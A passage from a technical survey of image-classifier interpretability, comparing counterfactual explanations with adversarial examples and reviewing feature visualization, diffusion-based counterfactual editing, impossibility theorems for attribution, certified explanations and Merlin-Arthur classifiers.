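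The change correctly shows the sign of all 3,072 weights. Since the weights all have the same size, the classifier's score for any picture depends only on how strongly the picture matches this pattern of pluses and minuses. The response claim therefore holds. The use claim also holds, because the classifier responds to the same pattern in ordinary photographs, so the pattern is not an artefact of the search. But a person who looks at the pattern sees speckle and has nothing to name, so the description claim is empty even though the explanation is exactly right about what the classifier uses.

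Using a different distance does not help much here. Under ordinary Euclidean distance, the smallest change that brings the score to zero moves every value by about 0.026. If the distance is the sum of absolute changes, that sum has to be 80, whether the search moves 80 values from one extreme to the other or spreads the change over all of them. Moving 80 values produces visible dots, while spreading the change makes it too faint to see, and neither result looks like a feature of a cat.

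Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, prove how close the two kinds of search come when the score is linear near the input. Let $m$ be the gap between the desired score and the present one. The smallest Euclidean change that closes the gap is

$$\delta = \frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

With suitable settings, the method of Wachter and colleagues returns this change, and so do two standard attacks, DeepFool and the attack of Carlini and Wagner. With other settings the results differ, but Pawelczyk and colleagues derive an upper limit on the distance between them. This limit shrinks as the original score approaches the target. A deep network is approximately linear only close to a given image. Its effective weights change from one image to the next, so a pattern found on one image may be irrelevant on another.

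Their experiments used synthetic points and tables of personal records, not images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS re-arrest data, they ranked the variables by how much each method changed them, then compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.97 between the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues and the attack DeepFool. It was 1.00, after rounding, between a counterfactual method and an attack that both search inside a generative model, a network that produces realistic data. When only one of the two methods searched inside a generative model, the correlation was 0.65 to 0.71. So the rankings depended more on what the search could vary than on whether the method was designed to explain or to attack.

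### Where explanation and attack differ

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, thinks the shared formula has misled people into treating the two as the same thing. In his definitions, an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas the classifier may be right or wrong about a counterfactual. A classifier that is always right therefore has no adversarial examples, but it can still have counterfactuals. Starting from a handwritten 3, a search could find the nearest image that this classifier calls a 9. That image would make a good counterfactual, but it would not be an adversarial example, because it would really be a 9.

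His other distinction is that an attacker accepts any misclassified input within some limit $\epsilon$ of the original, while a counterfactual must be the closest input of another class. Suppose a bank's model ignores gender and rejects a woman's application. The nearest successful application might differ from hers only in income, and one slightly further away might differ in both income and gender. If she saw only the second, she would wrongly conclude that the model had counted her gender against her.

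Freiesleben also offers a reason the formula usually produces attacks when the input is an image. Photographs of different classes lie far apart, and the training photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. A search for another class very close to a given photograph will therefore probably land in a region with no training examples, where the classifier extrapolates badly.

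The true label is a poor guide to the use claim, though, because it depends on what people see in the picture, not on how the classifier works. Suppose a smile detector really responds to bright pixels below the nose. A search that paints a complete smile produces a counterfactual, because the detector's answer is then correct. Painting only a white smear makes the answer wrong and the result adversarial, but the smear explains this detector better. Distance matters more than the true label, because a search with a stricter limit on distance removes changes that play no part in the decision. But which image counts as nearest depends on $d$, as it did in the law student's case.

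Browne and Swift argue that adversarial examples explain little because the search changes values that mean nothing to people, such as the redness of one pixel, whereas a loan applicant understands a change in income. Wachter and colleagues had suggested two other reasons, that adversarial examples spread the change over many variables and that they fall outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both. Su and colleagues fooled networks by changing a single pixel, and although that change is visible and as concentrated as possible, it explains nothing. Adversarial images also still work when printed and photographed with poor cameras, so it is hard to call them impossible.

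Browne and Swift would like counterfactuals about a network's hidden units, the intermediate values it computes between pixels and scores. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building", but would have labelled it "car" if hidden neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had been more active. Such an explanation requires that the neuron really has that meaning, and they doubt that most neurons have a meaning.

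Freiesleben objects that if adversarial examples differed from counterfactuals only in the meaning of their variables, people who attack loan models could simply use counterfactual methods. Ballet and colleagues instead built a separate attack for such data, which changes the fields that experts judge irrelevant to the decision. This is a good reason not to define adversarial examples by the meaning of their variables. More importantly, though, people still learn little from a change they cannot put into words. Freiesleben's criterion concerns whether the classifier's answer is true, while Browne and Swift's concerns whether a description claim is possible at all.

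### Images built from nothing

Some searches build an image without starting from a photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring picture so far for every class. In each round, it picks one of these pictures at random, mutates it and gets the classifier's scores for the result. If the new picture scores higher than the current best for any class, it replaces that picture. After thousands of rounds, many of the surviving pictures get very high scores. The algorithm uses only the scores, so query access to the classifier is enough.

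Nguyen and colleagues encoded pictures in two ways. In the first, each pixel could mutate independently, and the results looked like television static. In the second, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, so a single mutation could change a whole stripe or repeat a shape. These pictures were regular and often colourful. AlexNet classified one pattern of black and yellow bars as a school bus.

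The result supports a response claim, that black and yellow bars are enough for AlexNet to label an image a school bus. It adds little evidence that networks recognise school buses by their yellow, because the evolutionary search selects only for a higher score, so the image need not include everything the classifier normally relies on. The second encoding also makes stripes easy to find. Under Freiesleben's definitions, such a picture is neither a counterfactual nor an adversarial example, because there is no original for it to be close to and no true label for the classifier to miss.

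Feature visualization, also called activation maximisation, usually works with gradients instead. It starts from noise and repeatedly changes all pixels in the direction that raises one chosen value $a(x)$, which can be a class score or the activation of a single hidden unit:

$$\max_x\; a(x) - R(x)$$

Without the penalty $R$, the search tends to return fine noise because, as in the linear example, very many small changes add up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) discuss several remedies in *Feature Visualization*. One penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts, turns and rescales the picture slightly before every step, so that only patterns that tolerate these changes keep their effect. With such restrictions, the pictures begin to show fur, eyes, wheels and other things people can name.

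A person then judges from the picture what the unit seems to respond to. Browne and Swift describe one of the best cases, in which Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to golf balls, tennis balls, footballs and baseballs, much like the human category of sports balls. They also describe a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and others for which nobody could find a meaning. The clear cases seem to be the exception. The researcher also chooses the remedies that make the pictures legible, so part of what one sees comes from $R$ rather than the network. Later proofs set limits on how much such a picture can reveal about a unit's behaviour on ordinary images.

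### Photographs edited by a diffusion model

Most current methods for making counterfactual images use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It can turn pure noise into a new picture in many small steps, or turn a photograph with some noise added into a plausible variant of that photograph. These methods use the classifier to steer the edit and the diffusion model to keep the result looking like a photograph.

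DiME (2022), by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, was the first to do this. It adds a moderate amount of noise to, say, a portrait of an unsmiling person and then removes the noise step by step. At each step, the gradient of a loss shifts the picture towards the target class "smiling":

$$L = \lambda_c L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_p L_{\text{perc}} + \lambda_1 \|x' - x\|_1$$

This is the counterfactual objective with the distance split into two terms. $L_{\text{perc}}$ measures how the pictures differ in structure and appearance, and the last term measures how their pixels differ. The search varies the whole noisy picture, and a person compares the finished portrait with the original.

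The classifier was trained on clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. DiME therefore runs the remaining denoising steps each time it needs the classifier's gradient, and its computation grows with the square of the number of steps. ACE (2023), by the same team, starts with an ordinary adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model to suppress the parts of the change that look like noise. It then keeps the edit only where the image has changed noticeably and restores the original elsewhere.

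*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) builds on DiME, but estimates the clean picture in a single step and restricts where the edit can happen. At every step, it ranks all pixels by the size of the classifier's gradient and uses a mask to let only the top 5 per cent change for smiles, or the top 10 per cent for age. A second, smaller mask controls which changes reach the clean picture that the classifier sees. The method resets everything outside the masks to the original. Guo and colleagues report that it is more than 30 times faster than DiME and needs no further training.

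Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, drop the gradual removal of noise altogether. They mix the photograph with noise once, in the proportion

$$z = 0.6\,x + 0.4\,n$$

and then adjust $z$ up to 15 times at that same noise level. After each adjustment, a separately trained network turns $z$ into a clean picture in one step, the classifier scores it, and the search stops as soon as the target class reaches 85 per cent. Over 99 per cent of the successful searches stop within ten adjustments. A thousand edited portraits took 6.37 minutes, about a third of the time MaskDiME needed.

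Stopping early fits the aim of a minimal change. Zeng and colleagues found that without early stopping, the edits changed the classifier's output more but looked less realistic and altered more attributes besides the smile. By Freiesleben's strict definition, even FiRe's results are not counterfactuals, because a score of 85 per cent is well past the point at which the class changes.

Both of these methods allow changes only where the classifier's gradient is large, so a local edit, such as one confined to the mouth, is partly a result of the method's design. FiRe also keeps only the largest connected patch of the most important pixels, slightly widened, and restores the original image everywhere else. If a smile detector responded to both the mouth and the wrinkles around the eyes, and these formed separate patches, the final image could show a change in only one of them. If the eyes were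 left unchanged, a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the detector ignores them.

All these methods need gradients. Freiesleben notes that people who explain a model usually have full access to it and attackers usually don't, though researchers tend to assume the opposite. Attackers without access often train a copy of the model and attack the copy, because many adversarial examples work on both. He is wary of doing the same for explanations, since an explanation of the copy may not be true of the original.

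*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) describes TIME, a method that needs only images and the classifier's predictions. It teaches new "words" to Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that produces pictures from written descriptions. Each "word" is a list of numbers that takes the place of a real word in a description.

TIME first learns a word for what the dataset's images have in common, such as the typical framing of a celebrity portrait, from the classifier's training images without their labels. It then learns a word for each class, using only the images that the classifier assigned to that class. To edit a portrait, it finds the noise that would reproduce the picture under the description "not smiling", then regenerates the picture from that noise with the word for "smiling" in its place. If the classifier's output does not change, TIME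 tries again with stronger settings, for up to four attempts in all.

TIME optimises a word to reproduce the images in a class. It uses the classifier only to sort the training images and check the result, so it never optimises the classifier's score during the edit. With only four attempts, a pattern has very little chance of passing that check by accident, which makes TIME less exposed to search artefacts than the other methods. However, a class word can pick up anything the images in that class have in common, whether or not the classifier uses it. If smiling people in the dataset wore more make-up, the word for "smiling" might add make-up too, and TIME could then present a pattern in the data as a feature the classifier uses.

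Some of the results fit this concern. When Jeanneret and colleagues changed the apparent age of a face, TIME altered an average of 4.19 attributes, compared with about 1.5 for ACE, and a face recognition network matched only 79.3 per cent of the edited portraits to the original person. On street scenes, with a classifier that decides whether a car should stop or move on, TIME changed almost the entire picture and switched the decision in 81.8 per cent of cases. Even so, removing red lights and adding motion blur turned "stop" into "move". ACE switched the decision in 99.9 per cent of cases, mostly with small edits such as a different traffic light. Jeanneret and colleagues consider those edits accurate but too constrained to reveal what else the classifier has learned.

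Zeng and colleagues collected results for all five methods on the same task, changing whether a DenseNet-121 classifier sees a smile in portraits from the CelebA-HQ dataset:

| Method | Access needed | Target class reached | Attributes changed | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME (2022) | Gradients | 97.0% | 2.63 | 18.1 | 27.7 |
| ACE (2023) | Gradients | 95.0% | 1.56 | 3.2 | 20.2 |
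| TIME (2023) | Queries | 97.1% | 2.97 | 11.0 | 23.8 |
| MaskDiME (2026) | Gradients | 99.4% | 1.41 | 2.5 | 18.1 |
| FiRe (2026) | Gradients | 99.9% | 1.22 | 2.0 | 17.9 |

FID uses the internal features of another network to measure how far a set of generated pictures is from real photographs, and lower is better. It is biased toward methods that put original pixels back. When Jeanneret and colleagues left out this last step of ACE, its FID rose from 3.2 to 26.1. The split version compares edited portraits with photographs of other people, so unchanged pixels count for less. TIME is 5.9 points behind FiRe on the split version and 9.0 points behind on ordinary FID.

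A high success rate means that a search is good at changing the classifier's answer, and a low FID means that the results look like photographs. None of the columns measures faithfulness, so other experiments are needed to test whether keeping a search among realistic pictures also makes it more faithful.

### Searching for a feature that works everywhere

A counterfactual explains one photograph at a time. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, looked instead for a single visible feature that pushes many different photographs into the same wrong class. They used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture through a series of layers. The search changes the values $h$ in one of the generator's internal layers, and the remaining layers $G$ turn them into a patch. It then pastes the patch into many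 photographs $x$, with random variations $t$ such as small shifts and changes of colour, and minimises the average loss for the wrong class $l$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\text{loss}\big(\text{paste}(x,\, t(G(h+\delta))),\; l\big)\Big] + R(\delta)$$

The search can't easily produce speckle like that in the linear example, because changing an internal layer of the generator usually affects whole shapes and textures. Averaging over many photographs removes patterns that work on only one background. The penalty $R$ discourages, among other things, patches that look like the target class. Without it, the best patch for getting the answer "school bus" would be a picture of a school bus, and the classifier's correct answer would be uninformative.

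The result is a patch with recognisable colours and textures, and a person has to guess what it resembles. If it looks like a striped ball, they can paste a photograph of a real striped ball into other pictures and see whether the classifier makes the same mistake. If the real ball has no effect in this copy-and-paste test, "striped ball" was the wrong description of what the classifier responded to.

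Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the guess with SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), which they introduced in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022). For a chosen pair of classes, SNAFUE first generates artificial patches as above and records the internal activations they produce in the classifier. It then searches a large collection of natural image patches for those with the most similar activations. Finally, it pastes these into photographs of the first class and ranks them by how much they raise the score of the second. Casper and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet classifier and found hundreds of combinations that people could easily describe. Researchers have since tested both methods on classifiers with planted trojans.

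SNAFUE needs access to the classifier's internal activations, but anyone with query access can check its results. The search can vary only which natural patch goes into which photograph, so the combined image is synthetic even though its parts are real. The pasted square has hard edges and often the wrong size and lighting, and the ranking favours whichever of many candidates happened to work best. If a pasted patch makes the classifier mislabel cats, that shows only how it responds to the combined image. Testing whether it makes the same mistake when both things appear together in an ordinary photograph requires finding such photographs and submitting them.

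## Mathematical limits and guarantees

People use feature visualizations to predict how a hidden unit or a class score will respond to ordinary photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proved that such predictions come with almost no guarantee, even if the search that produced the visualization worked perfectly. Other proofs establish limits on what a saliency map can reveal. Some methods do give guarantees, and their main tool is adversarial search.

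### What the extremes reveal about the rest

Geirhos and colleagues assume the best case for feature visualization, in which the search finds the image $x_{\max}$ where a function $f$ is largest over all images, the image $x_{\min}$ where it is smallest, and the value of $f$ at each. A decoder is any rule, whether a person or a program applies it, that uses these two images and two values to predict $f(x)$ for every other image $x$. A decoder's error is its largest mistake on any image.

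One decoder takes no skill. It always guesses the midpoint between the two values, and since $f$ never leaves that range, its error is at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

By the theorem, for every decoder and every $f$, there is a function of the same type and with the same extremes as $f$ on which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range, so no decoder can guarantee a smaller error.

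Two functions of a single brightness value $x$ between 0 and 1 are enough to see why:

$$f_1(x) = x^{10}, \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - (1-x)^{10}$$

| $x$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x)$ | 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 1 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 0 | 0.651 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |

Both functions increase strictly from 0 to 1 and have the same minimum and maximum points, so a perfect feature visualization would be identical for the two. But they differ everywhere in between. At $x = 0.5$, any single prediction of the function's value is wrong by at least 0.499 for one of them, and higher powers bring this error arbitrarily close to 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues use piecewise linear functions, for which the error reaches exactly 0.5. Those functions have flat stretches where many points tie for the minimum or maximum, so they share their extreme points only if tied points count.

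The result holds for black boxes, neural networks, networks that fit some data distribution as well as possible, and functions that only rise or only fall. The decoder cannot even guarantee a correct answer about whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the proven minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half. Knowing a limit on how steeply $f$ can change helps only if that limit is tight.

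Linear functions are a surprising case. With one input, two points determine the line and the decoder is always right. With two inputs this fails, as these functions show:

$$g_1 = 0.99\,x_1 + 0.01\,(1-x_2), \qquad g_2 = 0.01\,x_1 + 0.99\,(1-x_2)$$

Both are largest at (1, 0) and smallest at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first gives 0.99 and the second 0.01. These extreme points show the sign of each weight but not its size. In the earlier example of the linear cat classifier, the signs were enough only because all the weights had the same size.

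Geirhos and colleagues accept that this may be only a worst case, and that training might never produce the functions in their counterexamples. These functions are simple enough for a network to learn, but how often training leads to them is an open problem.

They did show that a working classifier can contain such a case if somebody puts it there. In Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, they took a unit with response $F$ to feathers and a unit with response $D$ to doughnuts. They added a detector $z$ that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualization, and wired up a new unit:

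$$A = \max(0,\; D - kz) + \max(0,\; F + kz - k)$$

If $k$ is larger than any response, the first term is zero on photographs, which leaves $F$, and the second is zero on visualizations, which leaves $D$. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues made this change to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact circuit, but they also found that the unaltered network processes visualizations and photographs differently in most of its layers.

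Another reply is that people do learn something from these images. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues in 2021, participants who saw feature visualizations of a unit did better than chance at choosing which of two photographs activated it strongly. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee but not success on particular units. The task was also easier than predicting the unit's response to an arbitrary image, since one photograph produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one.

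Geirhos and colleagues add that a decoder that is right about one function must be wrong about another with the same extremes. This is true, but it matters in practice only if real networks contain the other function. They have some weak evidence that real units vary in this respect. Among 84 units of Inception-V1, people tended to find a unit easier to interpret when the search for its visualization began in a straighter line (a rank correlation with an absolute value of 0.36). A measure of straightness over the whole search showed no such relation.

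Practitioners also look at many images, often including the photographs that activate a unit most. The theorem extends to this, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ a short distance away. The argument is weaker when the photographs are a random sample instead of the top few, although the evidence then comes from the sample rather than the visualization. Such a sample can't rule out an unexpected response to some unusual image, but it shows how often a description of the unit predicts its response to similar pictures.

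### Limits on dividing a score among features

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of saliency maps has a similar problem, even though a map has a number for every pixel or region and so might seem to constrain the classifier much more tightly than two extremes do. They consider questions about small changes to one feature, such as whether the score would rise or fall if a pixel became slightly brighter.

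Their theorem has four premises, two about the method and two about the setting.

1. The method is complete, meaning that the importances $\Phi_j$ of all features add up to the difference between the score of the image and the average score on a baseline. The baseline is the image, or collection of images, that the method uses for comparison, much like a reference image:
$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$
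2. The method is linear. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then the importance of a feature depends only on its own function.
3. The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question. A black baseline meets this condition if the question is about brightness between 0.4 and 0.6.
4. The classifier could be any member of a rich class of functions. The class must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the image and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

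Now take two possible behaviours near the image, such as a rising and a falling score, and any rule that uses only the feature's importance to decide between them. Let $p$ be the rule's worst-case chance of being right about a rising score, and $q$ its worst-case chance of being right about a falling one. Then

$$p + q \le 1$$

A coin flip achieves the same, with a half for each.

The reason is easiest to see when the score depends on a single pixel. Suppose the pixel has brightness 0.5 and the baseline is black, with brightness 0. Linearity reduces the problem to that one pixel, and completeness then fixes its importance at $f(0.5) - f(0)$, which does not depend on the slope at 0.5. If the score is 0.6 at both brightness levels, the importance is zero, whether the score is rising, falling or flat at 0.5. If the score is 0.6 everywhere near 0.5 but 0.1 at black, the importance is 0.5, although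 a small change to the pixel would not affect the score.

The importance $f(0.5) - f(0)$ measures exactly how much the score would change if the pixel went black. It can be zero even if the classifier uses the pixel, and positive even if more brightness does not raise the score. The theorem is therefore partly about people using a measurement of one thing to answer a question about another. The disagreements over the bird in the earlier example had the same cause.

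The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the image, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature's value between the two. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, LIME, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image. It also does not cover sliding occlusion, whose importances for the bird were all zero and so do not add up to the 0.8 drop in score when everything is hidden.

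A method that the theorem does not cover can still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, one such method, correctly detects sensitivity to a feature if the change in that feature is small enough, but it can fail for larger changes.

Their experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived functions. They trained ten convolutional networks on each of three sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They then tested whether explanation methods could tell if brightening a given pixel would raise the score, and if the score was unusually sensitive to that pixel. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as random guessing. This is good evidence against reading a saliency map pixel by pixel, but weaker evidence about whole regions, because a single pixel in a photograph usually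 matters very little and few people consult a map to learn about one.

Bilodeau and colleagues also offer a way out, which is to query the classifier repeatedly. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in a feature. To find out whether a change of up to $\delta$ can move the score by $\varepsilon$, one tries $n$ random changes in that range and checks the scores. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

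$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a 92 per cent chance of detection. For ten pixels that change together, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90 per cent, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. One also has to know $L$, which queries alone do not reveal.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) later proved that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. Its worked examples are decision trees and lasso regression, not image classifiers. But Carter and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained on the same pictures responded to different pixels, which suggests that equally good image classifiers can also rely on different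 features.

### Certifying an explanation by adversarial search

Random queries can miss an exception. An exact adversarial search either finds an exception or proves that there is none, and Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, describe how to build explanations out of such proofs. Their explanation is a set $S$ of features that guarantees the class. If the features in $S$ keep their values, the class stays the same whatever happens to the others, within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the image:

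$$x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\text{ and }\; \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x)$$

The set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Sufficiency here is a much stronger condition than it is for Carter and colleagues' sufficient subsets, because the class must stay the same for any values the rest of the image takes within the distance, not just when a single reference image fills it in.

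One algorithm for finding a minimal sufficient set starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing a feature, it searches for an adversarial example that changes only the free features. It fixes the feature again if it finds one, and leaves it free if it proves that none exists. The features still fixed at the end form the set. Each feature needs only one check because freeing more features can't rule out an adversarial example that was already possible, so a feature that had to stay fixed will still have to later.

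Take a classifier with three yes-or-no features that answers "yes" when $x_1$ holds and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ holds. The input is (1, 1, 1), so the answer is "yes". For now, the distance is large enough for all three features to change.

| Feature to free | Still fixed | Input with the answer "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_2, x_3$ | (0, 1, 1) | Fix $x_1$ again |
| $x_2$ | $x_1, x_3$ | None | Leave $x_2$ free |
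| $x_3$ | $x_1$ | (1, 0, 0) | Fix $x_3$ again |

The search returns {1, 3}. If it had tried $x_3$ before $x_2$, it would have returned {1, 2}. These are the only two minimal sufficient sets.

We can also look for minimal changes, the smallest sets of features whose alteration can turn the answer into "no". Here they are {1} and {2, 3}. Every minimal sufficient set shares a feature with every minimal change. Otherwise, a change could alter the answer without changing any feature in a set that guarantees it.

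This relation makes it possible to compute either collection from the other. For example, a set that shares a feature with both {1} and {2, 3} must contain 1 and at least one of 2 and 3. The smallest such sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which are the minimal sufficient sets.

The same duality holds for the bird. If features can only be hidden, the minimal sufficient sets, which the preservation mask is meant to find, are {beak} and {wing}. The only minimal change, which the deletion mask is meant to find, is {beak, wing}. A counterfactual image and a sufficient set can therefore both be correct even if they look quite different. The duality also covers adversarial examples, because the features that an adversarial example alters always contain a minimal change.

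The guarantee holds only if the search finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. An ordinary attack can miss one, in which case the procedure leaves free a feature that it should have fixed, and the resulting set is not sufficient. Exact search avoids this but requires a full description of the network, so query access is not enough.

The guarantee also holds only within the chosen distance. A smaller distance can allow a shorter explanation, but the guarantee then covers fewer inputs. If the search for the three-feature classifier may change only one feature at a time, the only adversarial example is (0, 1, 1), and {1} becomes a minimal sufficient set. If two features may change, {1} is no longer sufficient, because (1, 0, 0) keeps feature 1 fixed but gets the answer "no".

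Even a valid certificate may not single out a meaningful feature. The linear cat classifier discussed earlier has 3,072 colour values and a score of 4. If every value may move by up to 8/255, each free value can lower the score by about 0.00157. It takes 2,550 free values to bring the score down to zero, so the class is safe as long as 523 values stay fixed. Any 523 values have an equally good certificate, and the procedure returns whichever ones it tested last. If each value may move only half as far, all of them together can lower the score by only 2.4, so none need to stay fixed and the minimal sufficient set is empty.

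The certificate proves a response claim about every image in a neighbourhood, whereas a single query tests only one. The certificate still does not establish the use claim. Most exact tools also treat every combination of pixel values as possible, so they may keep a pixel fixed only because of images that no camera would produce.

Size is the most serious practical obstacle. Freeing one pixel at a time in an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 50,176 exact searches. Grouping the pixels into 37 segments reduces this to 37, but each search still has to reason about the whole network. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* that formal methods for neural networks can take exponential time. Izza and Marques-Silva are more optimistic about explanations, because each check is a standard robustness problem and there has been an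 annual competition for tools that solve it since 2020. Any progress in those tools applies directly to computing explanations.

### Classifiers trained against an adversarial prover

Wäldchen and colleagues avoid exact search by training a new kind of classifier instead of explaining an existing one. The training uses roles taken from a protocol in complexity theory. Arthur is a classifier that receives only a small part of each image. Merlin selects a part that should help Arthur find the right class, and Morgana selects a part that should lead it to a wrong one. Arthur gets no information about which of them made the selection, and it may answer "don't know".

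Morgana is there to prevent a form of cheating. Suppose the task is to tell boats from islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could always select sea for boats and sky for islands. Arthur would then be right every time, although the presence of sea or sky doesn't indicate the class. But Morgana can select the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to sea and sky, so Merlin has to select the boat or the island itself.

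Two error rates summarise how well this works, and anyone can measure both on test images. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the rate at which Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's selection, and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which Morgana gets him to give a wrong one, each for the class where it is worse. Low values correspond to what the protocol calls completeness and soundness (this completeness has nothing to do with importances that add up). For two classes, Wäldchen and colleagues derive a lower limit on the precision of Merlin's selections, which is the probability that another image containing the same part also belongs to the same class:

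$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + (\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s / B}$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success at finding persuasive parts with Merlin's, and $\kappa$ measures a kind of correlation in the data that weakens the guarantee. With $\epsilon_c = 0.05$, $\epsilon_s = 0.01$ and $\alpha = B = 1$, the precision is at least 0.94 if $\kappa$ is 1 and at least 0.85 if $\kappa$ is 10. If $\kappa$ is 100, the lower bound drops to 0.44, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two equally common classes.

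Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate $\kappa$ with an invented dataset. One class has six pictures of a single fish, each a different fish, and one picture of six different fruits. The other class has six pictures of a single fruit, and one picture of all six fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so it is not evidence for either. But if Merlin selects fish for the first class and fruit for the second, Arthur classifies twelve of the fourteen pictures correctly, and Morgana can fool him only on the other two. Both error rates are only 1/7, but the precision is 0.5. The formula allows for this because $\kappa$ is 6 here.

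The weakness of the guarantee is that nobody can generally compute $\kappa$ or $\alpha$ for real data. Wäldchen and colleagues assume both are moderate and checked this indirectly on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 2 and 4. The same small group of pixels recurs in enough of these images that they could measure the precision directly. The precision was always above the calculated lower limit, close to it when Merlin could select many pixels and far above it when Merlin could select very few.

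They also tested whether Merlin could hide what Arthur relied on. Using census records instead of images, they trained Arthur to accept only men and penalised Merlin for selecting the entry for sex. When Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin conveyed the sex anyway by selecting education for men and working hours for women. When Morgana did influence training, Merlin went back to selecting the entry for sex, or, under a heavier penalty, Arthur's accuracy dropped to around chance. Post-hoc explanations, which describe a classifier after training, have no comparable protection against this manipulation.

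Arthur never sees the rest of the image, so there is much less doubt that he uses the selected part than with an ordinary saliency map. High precision also supports the data claim. However, neither result applies to a classifier already trained without Merlin and Morgana, and the selected part can still be spurious. If all the boat images in a dataset carried the same watermark, Merlin could select the watermark with perfect precision.

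Large photographs remain difficult. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, trained the pixel version on ImageNet and got 35.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.0 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Morgana fooled Arthur in only 0.35 per cent of cases, but a classifier that often answers "don't know" is hard to fool.

Their own version replaces pixels with concepts. The image-text model CLIP scores each photograph against a fixed list of words and phrases, and Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these scores to show Arthur. This raised accuracy on ImageNet to 67.0 per cent, and Morgana succeeded in 0.06 per cent of cases. On CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in a hundred classes, it reached 83.3 per cent and slightly outperformed ResNet-50, while the pixel version reached only 15.3 per cent.

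The precision formula is hard to check for CLIP's scores, because they vary continuously and the same combination hardly ever recurs in another photograph. Turan and colleagues therefore use the theory to motivate their design and do not measure the guarantee. The explanation also now consists of words, and another neural network, CLIP, scores how well each word fits the picture. Arthur may rely on the score for "coffee", but the game between Merlin and Morgana does not test the description claim that this score responds to coffee rather than to mugs or brown liquids.

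## Tests that look for artefacts of the search

Training with Merlin and Morgana protects only the classifier that goes through it. For an existing classifier, researchers can instead test the explanation method on a task with a known answer. For example, if a photograph shows only a lizard, a search for evidence of a limousine should find none.

### Searching for a class that is not there

Wagner and colleagues ran this test in 2019 on four convolutional networks. They used 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set that the network classified correctly with a score of at least 0.995. The target for each photograph was the class with the lowest score, or the second lowest if the network already gave that class to a plain grey image. As in the limousine example, the search started from grey and restored parts of the photograph. Wagner and colleagues dropped the usual penalty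 on the amount restored, so the search optimised only the score of the absent class. It succeeded on every photograph with every network.

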